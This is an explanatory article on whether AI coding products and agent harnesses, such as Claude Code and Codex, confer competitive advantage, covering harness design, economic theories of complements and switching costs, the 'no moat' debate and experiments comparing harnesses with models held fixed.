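# AI products and agent harnesses as sources of competitive advantage

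## Models, harnesses and products

A large language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. It needs other software to open files, run programs or carry information from one conversation to the next. The *harness* is the part of that software that runs the model through a task over many steps. It holds the standing instructions (the system prompt), offers the model tools, carries out the model's requests to use them, manages the text that goes into each step, and ends the run. A model running in a harness this way is an *agent*. A *product* is what the customer buys, and it adds an interface, connections to other software, permissions, billing and support to the model and harness. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples.

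The phrase "harness engineering" came into use only in February 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses. As the phrase has spread, so has the claim that the software around a model can matter as much as the model in determining who adopts an AI product and who stays with it. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness "beats a great model with a bad harness". Raschka makes the milder claim in *Components of A Coding Agent* that tools, memory and context management play as large a role as the model in many real applications. He also notes that people tend to conflate the model, its reasoning behaviour and the product when they discuss how well AI writes code.

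The claim that AI products and agent harnesses are sources of competitive advantage combines three claims. The *performance* claim is that the same model gets more work done, or does the same work for less money, in a better harness. The *adoption* claim is that people buy and keep a product because of what surrounds the model. The *advantage* claim is that whoever owns the harness or the product can keep customers and margins even after rivals offer something similar.

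Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another. If a change to a harness raises an agent's pass rate (the share of benchmark tasks it completes) by ten percentage points, that supports the performance claim, but it supports the advantage claim only if rivals can't make the same change. Sometimes they can. Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 versions of the same harnesses and found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's exact names for its hooks (scripts that run at set points in a task) and added an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings.

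Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for the performance claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model, but they limit this to long tasks and models of comparable ability. The restriction matters because *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variance in outcomes on a set of medical tasks to the model and only 12% to the harness.

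### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic documents a small job turn by turn. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. (To say that the model "decides" something means here only that the choice sits in the text the model generates. The harness's decisions sit in code that its programmers wrote, and in settings that the user or an employer chose.)

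Before the model receives the programmer's request, the harness puts other text before it. In Codex, this text includes instructions for the particular model, a definition of every tool, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The result depends heavily on this text. Raschka points out that "Fix the tests" is not a complete instruction, and a project file may contain the command that runs them.

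The model then chooses a tool and a command, and generates a request to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The request is only text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness checks whether the tool exists, whether the request has the right form and whether the user must approve it. Claude Code can ask the user for approval or, in its automatic mode, leave the decision to a classifier that blocks risky actions. If the request is refused, the model gets the refusal instead of a result and typically tries something else. Here the request is approved, so the harness runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failed tests, to the conversation.

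Next the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. The harness can read both at once because reading changes nothing, but it makes edits one at a time. Once both files are in the conversation, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests. The model alone determines what to change in the file. Before making the edit, Claude Code saves a copy of the file so that the user can undo the change.

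All three tests pass. In this run the model reran the tests without being required to, but some harnesses require checks. Barbaste and colleagues describe two open-source examples. Aider checks the code after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, by default for up to three further attempts. Hermes rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code and there is no evidence of a check since the change.

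The conversation grows with each turn, and each call to the model includes all of it, though providers bill the repeated part at a lower rate. Four turns fit easily, but a job with hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at one step. Engineers measure it in tokens, usually parts of words. The harness has to shorten the older text before the window is full. In the versions that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) covers, Claude Code did this at about 80% of a 200,000-token window and Codex at about 90% of a 272,000-token one. The harness triggers this step, and a model writes the summary that replaces the older text. The summary can omit details. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code inserts again with every request.

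The loop stops when the model generates a reply that contains no tool request, in this case "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The model's output therefore normally determines when the work ends, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the stopping rule as Claude's own judgement that it has finished or needs more information. The harness can also end the loop earlier, for example by limiting the number of turns. A limit of two turns would have ended this run before the edit. Google's harness, Gemini CLI, has a default limit of 100 turns, and the open-source harness OpenCode has none.

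*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness. It lists what M leaves undefined: which observations are available, which actions are permissible, where long-term state lives, how to validate a result and how to recover from a failure. Because completing a task requires both, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A model may have requested the right test command because it is a good model or because the harness had supplied the project's instructions. Zhang and colleagues object to leaderboards for this reason, since they credit the model alone with a score that the model and harness produced together.

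### From a hundred lines to a product

The smallest serious harness is mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the shell, the command line through which a program can do nearly anything a user can, and the conversation grows until the run ends. Barbaste and colleagues divide every harness into seven parts, and mini-SWE-agent is at or near the minimum in each. The right-hand column below draws on much larger systems, including OpenHands, another open-source harness.

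| Part of the harness | Its job | In mini-SWE-agent | In a large harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions; stops the run | One plain loop | OpenHands: a stored log of every event, with actions in parallel |
| Link to the model | Builds the prompt; speaks the provider's protocol | One call, one template | Hermes: five connection types, 29 provider profiles |
| Tools | Define and carry out what the agent can do | The shell | Claude Code: 43 tools |
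| Memory and context | Rations the context window; keeps knowledge between sessions | A list of messages that only grows | Codex: notes that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what is off limits | Limits on cost and steps | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, isolation on three operating systems |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | None | Claude Code: agents that start other agents |
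| Extensions | Let users add abilities | Replaceable Python components | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

The small harness scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked by hand, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page. Developers' own figures from spring 2026 put OpenHands at 77.6%, Claude Code at 72.7% and Codex at 69.1%. These numbers come from different models and different dates, so they can't rank the harnesses, and Barbaste and colleagues dropped them from their main comparison for that reason. But they show that a harness of a hundred lines can score in the same range as one of a million. This counts against any strong form of the performance claim, at least on this sort of repair job. The makers of mini-SWE-agent attribute much of its result to the models. In 2024 they had worked hard on special tools and interfaces, and a year later better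 models no longer needed many of them. SWE-bench now keeps a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in this harness, so that differences in score come from the models.

Most of the code in systems like Codex and OpenCode is there to make them safer, more convenient or easier to extend, and benchmark scores reflect little of that. Codex had about 1.1 million lines of code in July 2026, and a good part of them handled plugins, a voice feature and communication between its apps. Roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop apps and its developer kit.

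Several products can share one harness. OpenAI uses the same harness for its command-line tool, its cloud service and its extension for the VS Code editor, according to Bolin. Claude Code likewise runs the same loop in the terminal, on the web, in a desktop app and inside the workplace chat program Slack. A customer who moves between one company's versions gets a different interface but the same agent. Cursor, from the company Anysphere, started as a code editor and added an agent, and it offers models from several labs.

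Permissions are another part of the product. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes between instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and managed policies. An instruction in a project file is a preference, which the model may fail to follow. A permission rule is a control in the harness, while a sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. A managed policy comes from the employer, and an employee cannot unset it. According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, managed policies govern which tools and commands the agent can use and which network destinations it can reach. They also cover connectors, which link an agent to outside services such as a company's database.

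The same model and harness can be sold as quite different products. According to Anthropic's guide for business customers, a company can use Claude Code through Anthropic's developer Console or on an Enterprise plan. The Console has no audit log or custom roles. The Enterprise plan has audit logs, lets security staff retrieve session transcripts, and offers roles that let one administrator handle billing while another manages user accounts. *Codex Enterprise Admin Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a comparable set-up for Codex, with three kinds of administrator, one of which can read the audit logs but cannot change anything.

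None of these features makes the agent better at fixing auth.ts, but a company that has to account for every change to its software might still refuse to buy an agent without them. We would need evidence about buyers to know how often such features decide a purchase.

### Open and closed

Some companies release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Users can run these models on their own machines or rent them from whichever provider is cheapest. Frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train models at or near the highest current level of ability, sell access to their leading models but don't release the weights. A harness can also be open or closed, depending on whether its owner publishes the source code, and this choice is independent of whether a model's weights are open.

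Claude in Claude Code is a closed model in a closed harness. GPT models in Codex's command-line tool are closed models in an open harness, since OpenAI publishes the tool's code. Moonshot AI's Kimi models in Kimi CLI are open models in an open harness. An open model in a closed harness is also easy to set up. Developers run GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, inside Claude Code through a provider that imitates Anthropic's API.

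Some harnesses are open and belong to no model maker. OpenCode had about 184,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, the most of any dedicated coding agent, though stars measure interest and are weak evidence of use. Pi, a deliberately small harness with seven tools, connects to 35 model providers. A developer who dislikes a lab's own harness can therefore often use the lab's model with a different one.

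An owner's decision to keep a harness open or closed may not last. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, but in June 2026 it ended the service for consumers and replaced it with a closed successor, Antigravity CLI. Claude Code's design became open without Anthropic's consent. After its source code was exposed in March 2026, volunteers rewrote the design in Python and Rust, and their version, Claw Code, collected about 100,000 stars within days. A harness seems easier to copy than a model, because nobody can rebuild a model's weights by reading about its design.

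In spring 2026, Raschka suspected that GLM-5 could perform about as well as GPT-5.4 in Codex or Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code if it ran in a similar harness. He called this speculative and added that some extra training for the particular harness usually helps. If he was right, a good harness narrows the gap between open and closed models, and a lab whose harness anyone can imitate has a smaller competitive advantage than its pass rates suggest.

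### Which evidence bears on which claim

The performance claim is the easiest to test. An experimenter can hold the model fixed, change the harness, and count the tasks completed and the tokens each one used. The main difficulty is random variation, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. In *MedicalHarness*, differences between runs that varied only in their random seed accounted for 18% of the variance, more than the harness did. A gain from a new harness is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the change produced by rerunning the same setup.

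Evidence for the adoption claim comes from usage logs, payment data and company accounts, which show what people chose, and from surveys, which show the reasons they give. Unlike experiments, these sources do not vary the model, harness and product separately. Someone who pays for Claude Code gets all three from Anthropic together, so a rise in sales alone does not show which one the customer wanted. Cases where only one of the three changed are stronger evidence.

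Showing that a product or harness gives a company a lasting advantage requires evidence over time on how many customers use several suppliers at once, how difficult or expensive it is for them to switch, and whether companies that led with a better product kept their lead after others copied it. Economic theory can be used to predict when a lead should last, and company histories can show whether it did. But even the leading harnesses have existed for less than two years. OpenAI, for example, launched Codex's command-line tool in April 2025.

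## What economic theory says about where the profit goes

A company can invent something valuable, be the first to sell it, and still lose most of the profit to others. The economist David Teece gave the classic explanation in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986). He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to the owners of *complementary assets*, the other things needed to bring the invention to customers, such as factories, distributors and repair staff.

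His main example, in a revised version called *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, and EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. By then EMI had lost the market. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing for the scanner than for their usual equipment, and EMI couldn't provide them. General Electric and Technicare could, because they already sold medical machines. Once the scanner was on sale, they could also take it apart and copy its main features.

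An inventor's share of the profit depends first on how hard the invention is to copy. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, while anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a published method for solving planning problems. The share also depends on what kind of asset the inventor needs to sell the invention. A factory that makes running shoes is *generic* because it can make almost anyone's shoes, so its owner has little power over the inventor. An asset is *specialized* if it depends on the invention or the invention depends on it, and Teece calls it *cospecialized* if each depends on the other. In the extreme case, established companies could take all the profit because the invention is easy to copy and they completely control a specialized asset.

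A harness looks like the easily copied invention in Teece's theory, as the volunteers' copy of Claude Code suggests. If so, the profit from a harness should go to whoever owns something scarce that every harness needs, perhaps a frontier model or an established route to corporate customers. But if rivals train models that are just as good, the model is no longer scarce either, and the product around it may decide who earns the money.

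Early in an industry, companies compete over designs, and complementary assets matter little. Once one design becomes standard, competition shifts to price, scale and distribution. Codex has adopted Claude Code's hook names, which is a small sign that coding harnesses are converging on a standard design. If they are, a company with a large sales force stands to gain more over the next few years than one with a slightly better agent loop.

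### Cheap complements

Two goods are complements if people tend to use them together, like cars and petrol. Demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Joel Spolsky concluded in his essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditizing a good means creating so much competition between near-identical versions that its price falls close to its cost.

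Microsoft encouraged competition among personal computer makers. It deliberately kept its operating system licence to IBM non-exclusive so that it could sell the same system to Compaq and the other companies that cloned IBM's machine. Computers became cheap, more people bought them, and every buyer needed an operating system. *Laws of Tech* describes this strategy as an alternative to vertical integration, in which a company dominates one layer and encourages so much competition in the next that no rival monopolist can arise there.

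This puts labs and independent harness makers at odds. A lab that sells tokens gains when good harnesses are free, because every extra agent run uses more tokens. OpenAI published the code of Codex's command-line tool, which fits that interest, though it may have had other reasons. Spolsky concedes that his account of Netscape's open browser credits its managers with more strategy than they probably had. An independent harness maker such as Cursor, which offers models from several labs, gains when models are cheap and interchangeable.

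A free product isn't a commodity if people find it hard to switch to, though. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and keep working. But he wouldn't switch to Mozilla, which was free and had every feature he wanted, because he was used to one keyboard shortcut in his old browser. A model behind a widely imitated API is perhaps closer to the hard drive, while a harness is more like the browser because a team builds up permission rules, project instructions and habits around it.

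Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, tried to predict which layer would become the commodity. He explained his theory in a March 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). Products usually improve faster than customers can use the improvements. While a product is not yet good enough, the best version comes from a company that designs all the parts together, because standard connections between parts would limit its engineers. That company earns most of the profit. IBM once had 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of that market's profits, according to *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden.

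Once a product is more than good enough, customers start to care about getting exactly what they want, quickly. Companies then build the product from standard parts. Because any competitor can assemble those parts, the profit moves to whichever part still limits performance. In personal computers, those parts were Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating system, both of which IBM had chosen to buy rather than make. *The Innovator's Solution* calls this the "law of conservation of attractive profits": when one layer becomes a commodity, a neighbouring layer stops being one.

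If models still aren't good enough for the work people want done, this theory implies that more of the profit should go to the labs, especially those that design a model and a harness together. If models are already better than most buyers need, more of it should go to whoever owns the harness or the product. Both could be true for different buyers. A team that wants its login tests fixed may already have a better model than it needs, while a team doing original research may not have one that is good enough.

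The theory is much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. At the 2004 talk, Christensen said the value of Red Hat, which sells a version of the free Linux operating system, lay in the software that kept Linux running. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who was in the audience, disagreed and said it lay in the work of assembling the parts. Christensen also said he expected mobile phones to become modular and the money to move away from the handset. Three years later Apple launched the iPhone, an integrated handset that became one of the most profitable products in history.

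### Two monopolists and one price

Price is another reason for a lab to own a product. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined that one company owned all the copper, another owned all the zinc, and both metals were used only to make brass. He showed that brass would cost more than if one company owned both metals.

Replace copper with a model and zinc with a harness. The lab charges *m* per task, the harness maker charges *h*, and the customer pays *p* = *m* + *h*. At that price customers buy F(*p*) tasks. Leave costs out. The lab chooses *m* to make *m*F(*p*) as large as possible, taking *h* as given, and the harness maker does the same with *h*. Writing F′ for the change in sales as the price rises, the two conditions are:

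F(*p*) + *m*F′(*p*) = 0 and F(*p*) + *h*F′(*p*) = 0

Adding the two equations and dividing by two gives F(*p*) + ½*p*F′(*p*) = 0. A company that owned both products would maximize *p*F(*p*), and its condition is F(*p*) + *p*F′(*p*) = 0. The loss of sales from a higher price has only half the weight in the first equation, so the total price is higher when separate companies sell the products than when one company owns both.

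Suppose customers would use 100,000 tasks a month if they were free, and 1,000 fewer for each cent charged per task. Two separate owners would each charge 33⅓ cents per task, so customers would pay 66⅔ cents and buy about 33,000 tasks, and the owners would earn about $22,200 between them. A single owner would charge 50 cents, sell 50,000 tasks and earn $25,000, which leaves both customers and owners better off.

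The separate owners can see this and still not cut their prices. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) explains why with the example of a town that has one seller of peanut butter and one of jelly, where customers eat the two only together. Each seller charges $4.00 a jar and earns $4 million a year. If both cut the price to $3.60, each would earn $4.16 million. But if the jelly seller alone cut its price to $3.20, lowering the combined price by the same 80 cents, it would earn only $3.12 million, because it would pay for the whole price cut and the peanut butter seller would share the extra sales.

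In practice, a lab usually publishes its price first, and the harness maker then adds a margin. Linnemer (2022) shows that setting prices in sequence usually makes the total price higher still, though it can be lower for some unusual shapes of demand. In the example above, the total rises to 75 cents.

Cournot's argument for integration requires two sellers with power over price. If customers can get a good harness for free, *h* is zero, the lab charges 50 cents, and by this argument it gains nothing from owning a harness too. The same goes for a harness maker that can rent an open-weight model at close to cost. The argument is therefore weakest where free harnesses or open-weight models are good.

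Even two monopolists may be able to avoid the problem. *Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads* compared coal routes where one railroad owned both stretches of track with routes where two railroads owned one each. The study did not find that the split routes cost more, which suggests that the railroads had agreed on something close to the single-owner price. A lab and a large harness maker could do the same with a volume discount. Hovenkamp, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that in many competitive markets separate mark-ups increase the two firms' joint profits, because they commit the firms to competing less aggressively with rivals.

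Integration also has a drawback that is absent from Cournot's example, because copper doesn't become outdated as models do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a separate model developer and deployer with a merged company that does both. The merged company pays no internal licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the product to the model. But if it must use its own model, it can't switch when an entrant offers one that is easier to adapt. A lab's product therefore gets worse relative to its rivals whenever the lab's model does, while Cursor can offer its users whichever model is ahead.

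### When a customer stays

Unlike Cournot's customers, most buyers of coding agents have other sellers to choose from, but the trouble of switching may keep them from leaving. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) defines a switching cost as an investment specific to one seller that the buyer would have to repeat for another. Some are learning costs, which a buyer incurs only once, so a developer who has learned both Codex and Claude Code can move between them without learning either again. Others are transactional and recur with every switch, like the cost of returning rented equipment.

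Let *v*₁ be the value of a task done with the current supplier and *p*₁ its price, with *v*₂ and *p*₂ for the rival. Let *s* be the switching cost, spread over the tasks in the period that the customer is considering. Staying is worth *v*₁ − *p*₁ per task, and leaving is worth *v*₂ − *p*₂ − *s*. The customer stays if the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

*v*₁ − *p*₁ + *s* ≥ *v*₂ − *p*₂

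Suppose a team runs 10,000 tasks a month, and a rival agent would do them equally well for $1 less per task. Moving would cost $60,000 in security reviews, rewritten permission rules and lost time. The team would save $10,000 a month, so it would recover the cost in six months. If it plans a year ahead, *s* is 50 cents a task, less than the $1 saving, and it should move. If it plans only three months ahead, *s* is $2 and it should stay. If the current agent's work is worth 60 cents more per task than the rival's, the net saving falls to 40 cents and the team needs 15 months to recover the cost.

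The savings from switching last only until the current supplier catches up, and in this market the lead changes often. If the team expects its supplier to match the rival within eight weeks, moving would save it only about $18,000. Frequent releases can therefore give customers a reason to stay, even though they look like fierce competition. But rivals can reduce *s*, which is the purpose of Codex's importer for Claude Code's settings and sessions. A team that already uses both products has also paid most of its switching costs, so even a small difference in price or quality can lead it to use the other product for its next task.

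Being able to keep customers doesn't guarantee a profit. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical companies sell to one customer over two periods, and supplying the customer costs *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second. In the second period the rival can offer a price as low as *c*₂, but switching would cost the customer another *s*, so the current supplier can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*. Both companies anticipate this, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to *c*₁ − *s*. If supplying the customer costs $100 in each period and *s* is $30, the customer pays $70 and then $130, for a total of $200, the same as with no switching cost.

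The paper calls this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". It says real markets don't work as neatly as the model, and it concludes that switching costs usually raise profits, partly because companies concentrate on their own customers and make less effort to win each other's. Still, the model suggests that the customers an AI company attracts early on with a subscription priced below cost may be worth less than they look, even if all of them stay.

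Switching costs also do little to protect a company from rivals that go after new customers. A company that must charge everyone the same price is tempted to keep it high because its existing customers can't easily leave. A smaller rival can then offer a lower price to customers who haven't chosen yet, and in a young market they may account for most of the future demand.

### Three tests for a lasting advantage

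Together, these theories imply that a harness is a lasting advantage only if customers value it, rivals cannot copy it soon, and the gain goes to its owner instead of to the model supplier or the customer.

A new harness that cuts the cost of a task by $1 creates $1 of value only if the task then costs $1 less than it would with the customer's best alternative, which may be a free harness with a hundred lines of code. Many improvements will look smaller on that comparison than they do in an announcement.

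Whether a harness passes the copying test depends on what produces the saving. If the saving comes from a better way of shortening old text, a competitor can read about the method or work it out, and the advantage lasts only until then. Security approvals from a thousand large companies take much longer to reproduce. A model that its maker has trained on the harness's own tools might also take much longer, and it would be a cospecialized asset in Teece's sense.

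Even if a harness saves a dollar in a way that is hard to copy, someone other than its maker may end up with that dollar. Several companies selling good harnesses and competing on price would pass the saving on to customers. A customer could also build its own harness. And a lab whose model the harness needs could raise the model's price by 90 cents.

A lab can do something subtler than raise its price if it sells a competing product of its own. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a lab that sells model access to app makers while running a rival app, and asks when it pays to give those app makers slower service, shorter context limits or fewer features. The lab gains customers for its own app and loses the fees of app makers who give up or go elsewhere. Worse service for rivals pays if:

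α*m*·*s*ᵤ[(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] > *pρη*/*q*

Here α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model service, and *m* is the lab's margin on its own app. The lab's app has market share *s*ᵤ and each rival has share *s* (not to be confused with switching costs). On the right, *p* is the price of access, *q* is the quality of rivals' service, *ρ* is the chance that a rival is in the market, and *η* measures how strongly that chance responds to quality. The temptation grows with the margin on the lab's own app. It shrinks when access fees are high or when app makers can easily leave, and software that routes requests between several labs' models makes leaving easier.

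Besanson identifies coding agents for large companies as a segment where Anthropic has a stronger incentive of this kind, because Claude Code competes there with products built on Anthropic's own API. He treats access to restricted models as a separate way to favour some customers over others. However, his model includes only one lab, and he describes his numbers for particular companies as a comparison of risks under stated assumptions. The model describes an incentive and is not evidence that any lab has acted on it.

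A lab that owns its harness doesn't have to worry about its model supplier, but its profit comes from the model and the harness together. To separate the two for Claude Code, one could compare its margin with what Anthropic earns selling the same model through its API to people who use another harness. Only the difference, after the cost of building and running Claude Code, could be credited to the harness.

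### The "no moat" debate

Investors call a lasting protection against competitors a moat, a term associated with Warren Buffett. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo saying that the company had no moat, according to Fortune (2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the memo a month later as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), and noted that SemiAnalysis disagreed with it.

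Sernau's argument began with LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked that March. Within weeks, outside developers were adapting it for around $100 by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one comparison, users preferred one of these adapted models to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable, and that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI's unless it changed course.

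People who quote the memo's title tend to leave out what he recommended. He was pessimistic about selling access to a model but quite optimistic about owning what people build around one. He thought Meta was the clear winner because everyone was building on its design, and he pointed to Chrome and Android as cases where Google had profited by giving software away and owning the platform, which is close to Spolsky's advice.

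The strongest believers in harnesses accept much of this. In *The Harness Is The Product (and Other Hot Takes)* (2026), the engineer Dave Beckett writes, "The model is the engine. The harness is the car," and argues that nobody buys an engine. He noticed that GPT-5.4 seemed better in Cursor than in OpenAI's ChatGPT. But he limits the claim to models below the frontier, and he guesses that open-source harnesses are about three months ahead of commercial ones, which pick up their ideas. If he is right about that, most harness features fail the copying test within a few months.

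In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026), the entrepreneur Stephen Messer advises customers to rent models but own their harnesses. He thinks labs are losing their technical lead and will try to keep customers through inertia. He compares them to Oracle, whose databases supported both the public SQL standard and a private language, PL/SQL. Companies wrote decades of business logic in PL/SQL, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting it all. Beckett and Messer both think the harness is the layer that matters, but if customers own theirs, as Messer advises, companies that sell harnesses will keep little of the gain.

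Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, agrees with the critics that any single model soon becomes a commodity, but thinks labs can still profit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI release a leading model every eight weeks or so, so by the time an open model catches up with a closed one, a newer closed model is available. Buyers still pay several times more per token for closed models, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. Nicolas also cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%. But gross margin excludes the cost of training the next model, which a lab must pay repeatedly if it profits only by staying ahead.

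| Position | Who should profit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No moat (the 2023 memo) | Owners of popular open platforms; nobody who only sells access to a model | Buyers keep paying extra for closed models on work where blind comparisons find free ones just as good |
| The harness is scarce (Beckett; Messer, for customers who own theirs) | The harness's owner | Customers change harness whenever another lab's model takes the lead, or free harnesses match each new feature within months and prices fall to cost |
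| Staying ahead (Nicolas) | Labs that keep releasing the best model | The price premium disappears while the technical lead stays as long as before, or a lab that has fallen behind for several releases keeps its customers and prices |

Growth at a lab that owns both a leading model and a popular harness fits the second and third positions equally well. The two can be told apart when such a lab loses its technical lead for a few months while its harness stays as good as ever. Even then, existing customers would be a poor guide, because those who stay may only be avoiding the expense and effort of switching, and retention figures can't separate that from satisfaction. New customers don't have that reason to choose the lab, so if they keep choosing its product while a better model is available elsewhere at a similar price, something other than the model is attracting them.

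## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

A model's pass rate on the same tasks can differ greatly between harnesses. In one published comparison, a model solved twice as many tasks in one harness as in another. But the size of the difference depends heavily on which harnesses the experimenters picked, and several of the best-known figures come from companies that sell one of the harnesses compared.

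### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang and colleagues think the harness is often the limit that holds results back, so that relaxing other limits does little. They call this the *binding constraint thesis* and restrict it to long tasks and comparable models.

To test this, they split up the variance in scores. Let *B* be the score of a particular model in a particular harness, *b*ₘ a model's average score over all the harnesses, and *b*ₕ a harness's average score over all the models. Then:

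Var(*B*) = Var(*b*ₘ) + Var(*b*ₕ) + interaction

The remaining variance is the interaction, which arises when a harness helps some models more than others. The thesis would be false if, in those cases, models accounted for more of the variance than harnesses did.

Their own experiment used three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pairing. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history at every step and had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened old history, offered fewer tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the work after each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier checkpoint. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

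| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

For these nine scores, the formula gives a variance of 0.56 squared points for the models, 16.67 for the harnesses and 1.81 for the interaction. The harnesses account for about 88% of the total variance and the models for 3%. Each model came first in a different one of the three harnesses, so the top model on a leaderboard would have depended on which harness it used.

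The run records suggest why the harnesses produced different results. In the minimal harness, the model often found a plausible fix but ran out of its 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke previously passing tests. The improved harness limited the model to a narrower range of actions. The full harness caught failed edits and fixes that repaired one test while breaking others.

The 88% figure depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose models within 0.8 points of each other on a public coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harnesses' share would have dropped to 14%, even though they would have helped each model just as much. This may partly explain why *MedicalHarness* found nearly the reverse split. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their ratio is universal,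 and they concede that harnesses also affect scores on the leaderboard they used to find comparable models.

The gains in points are easier to interpret. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. But the minimal harness never retries a failed command, so few people would pay for an agent that uses it. Moving from the improved to the full harness is closer to a choice between real products, and it added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

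Zhang and colleagues also collect results from public leaderboards. The most quoted result is for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks. The model scored 45.9% in SEAL, the harness that the leaderboard uses for every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The top six models were only 4.9 points apart in SEAL, so changing the harness raised the score by about twice the gap between the best and sixth-best models. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. The comparison also favors Claude Code, because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness.

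### General and specialist harnesses

Some of the largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They built a generalist harness for three of the benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions throughout, and compared it with a specialist harness on two of them. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 coding tasks, the specialist was SWE-agent, which has its own commands for editing code.

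In the resulting scores that Zhang and colleagues quote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell by nearly 48 points.

A buyer would probably never see gaps like these, because someone who wants software repaired chooses among harnesses built for that job, and the generalist is not a serious competitor there. The comparison shows how much a model loses without suitable tools, not how much one good product gains over another. With only 50 tasks, each task also moves the score by two points. Still, the specialist harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these coding tasks and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers.

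Bugs also complicate these comparisons, because a bug lowers a harness's score just as a poor design does. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. A mistake in a harness can also raise its score. One harness for a customer-service benchmark had real test examples in its instructions, and Kapoor and colleagues dropped it from the analysis after discovering this.

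They also compared two specialist harnesses for web browsing. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. If a company sells one harness with a choice of models, a design that suits one lab's models may therefore hold back another's.

### Redesigning a harness by hand

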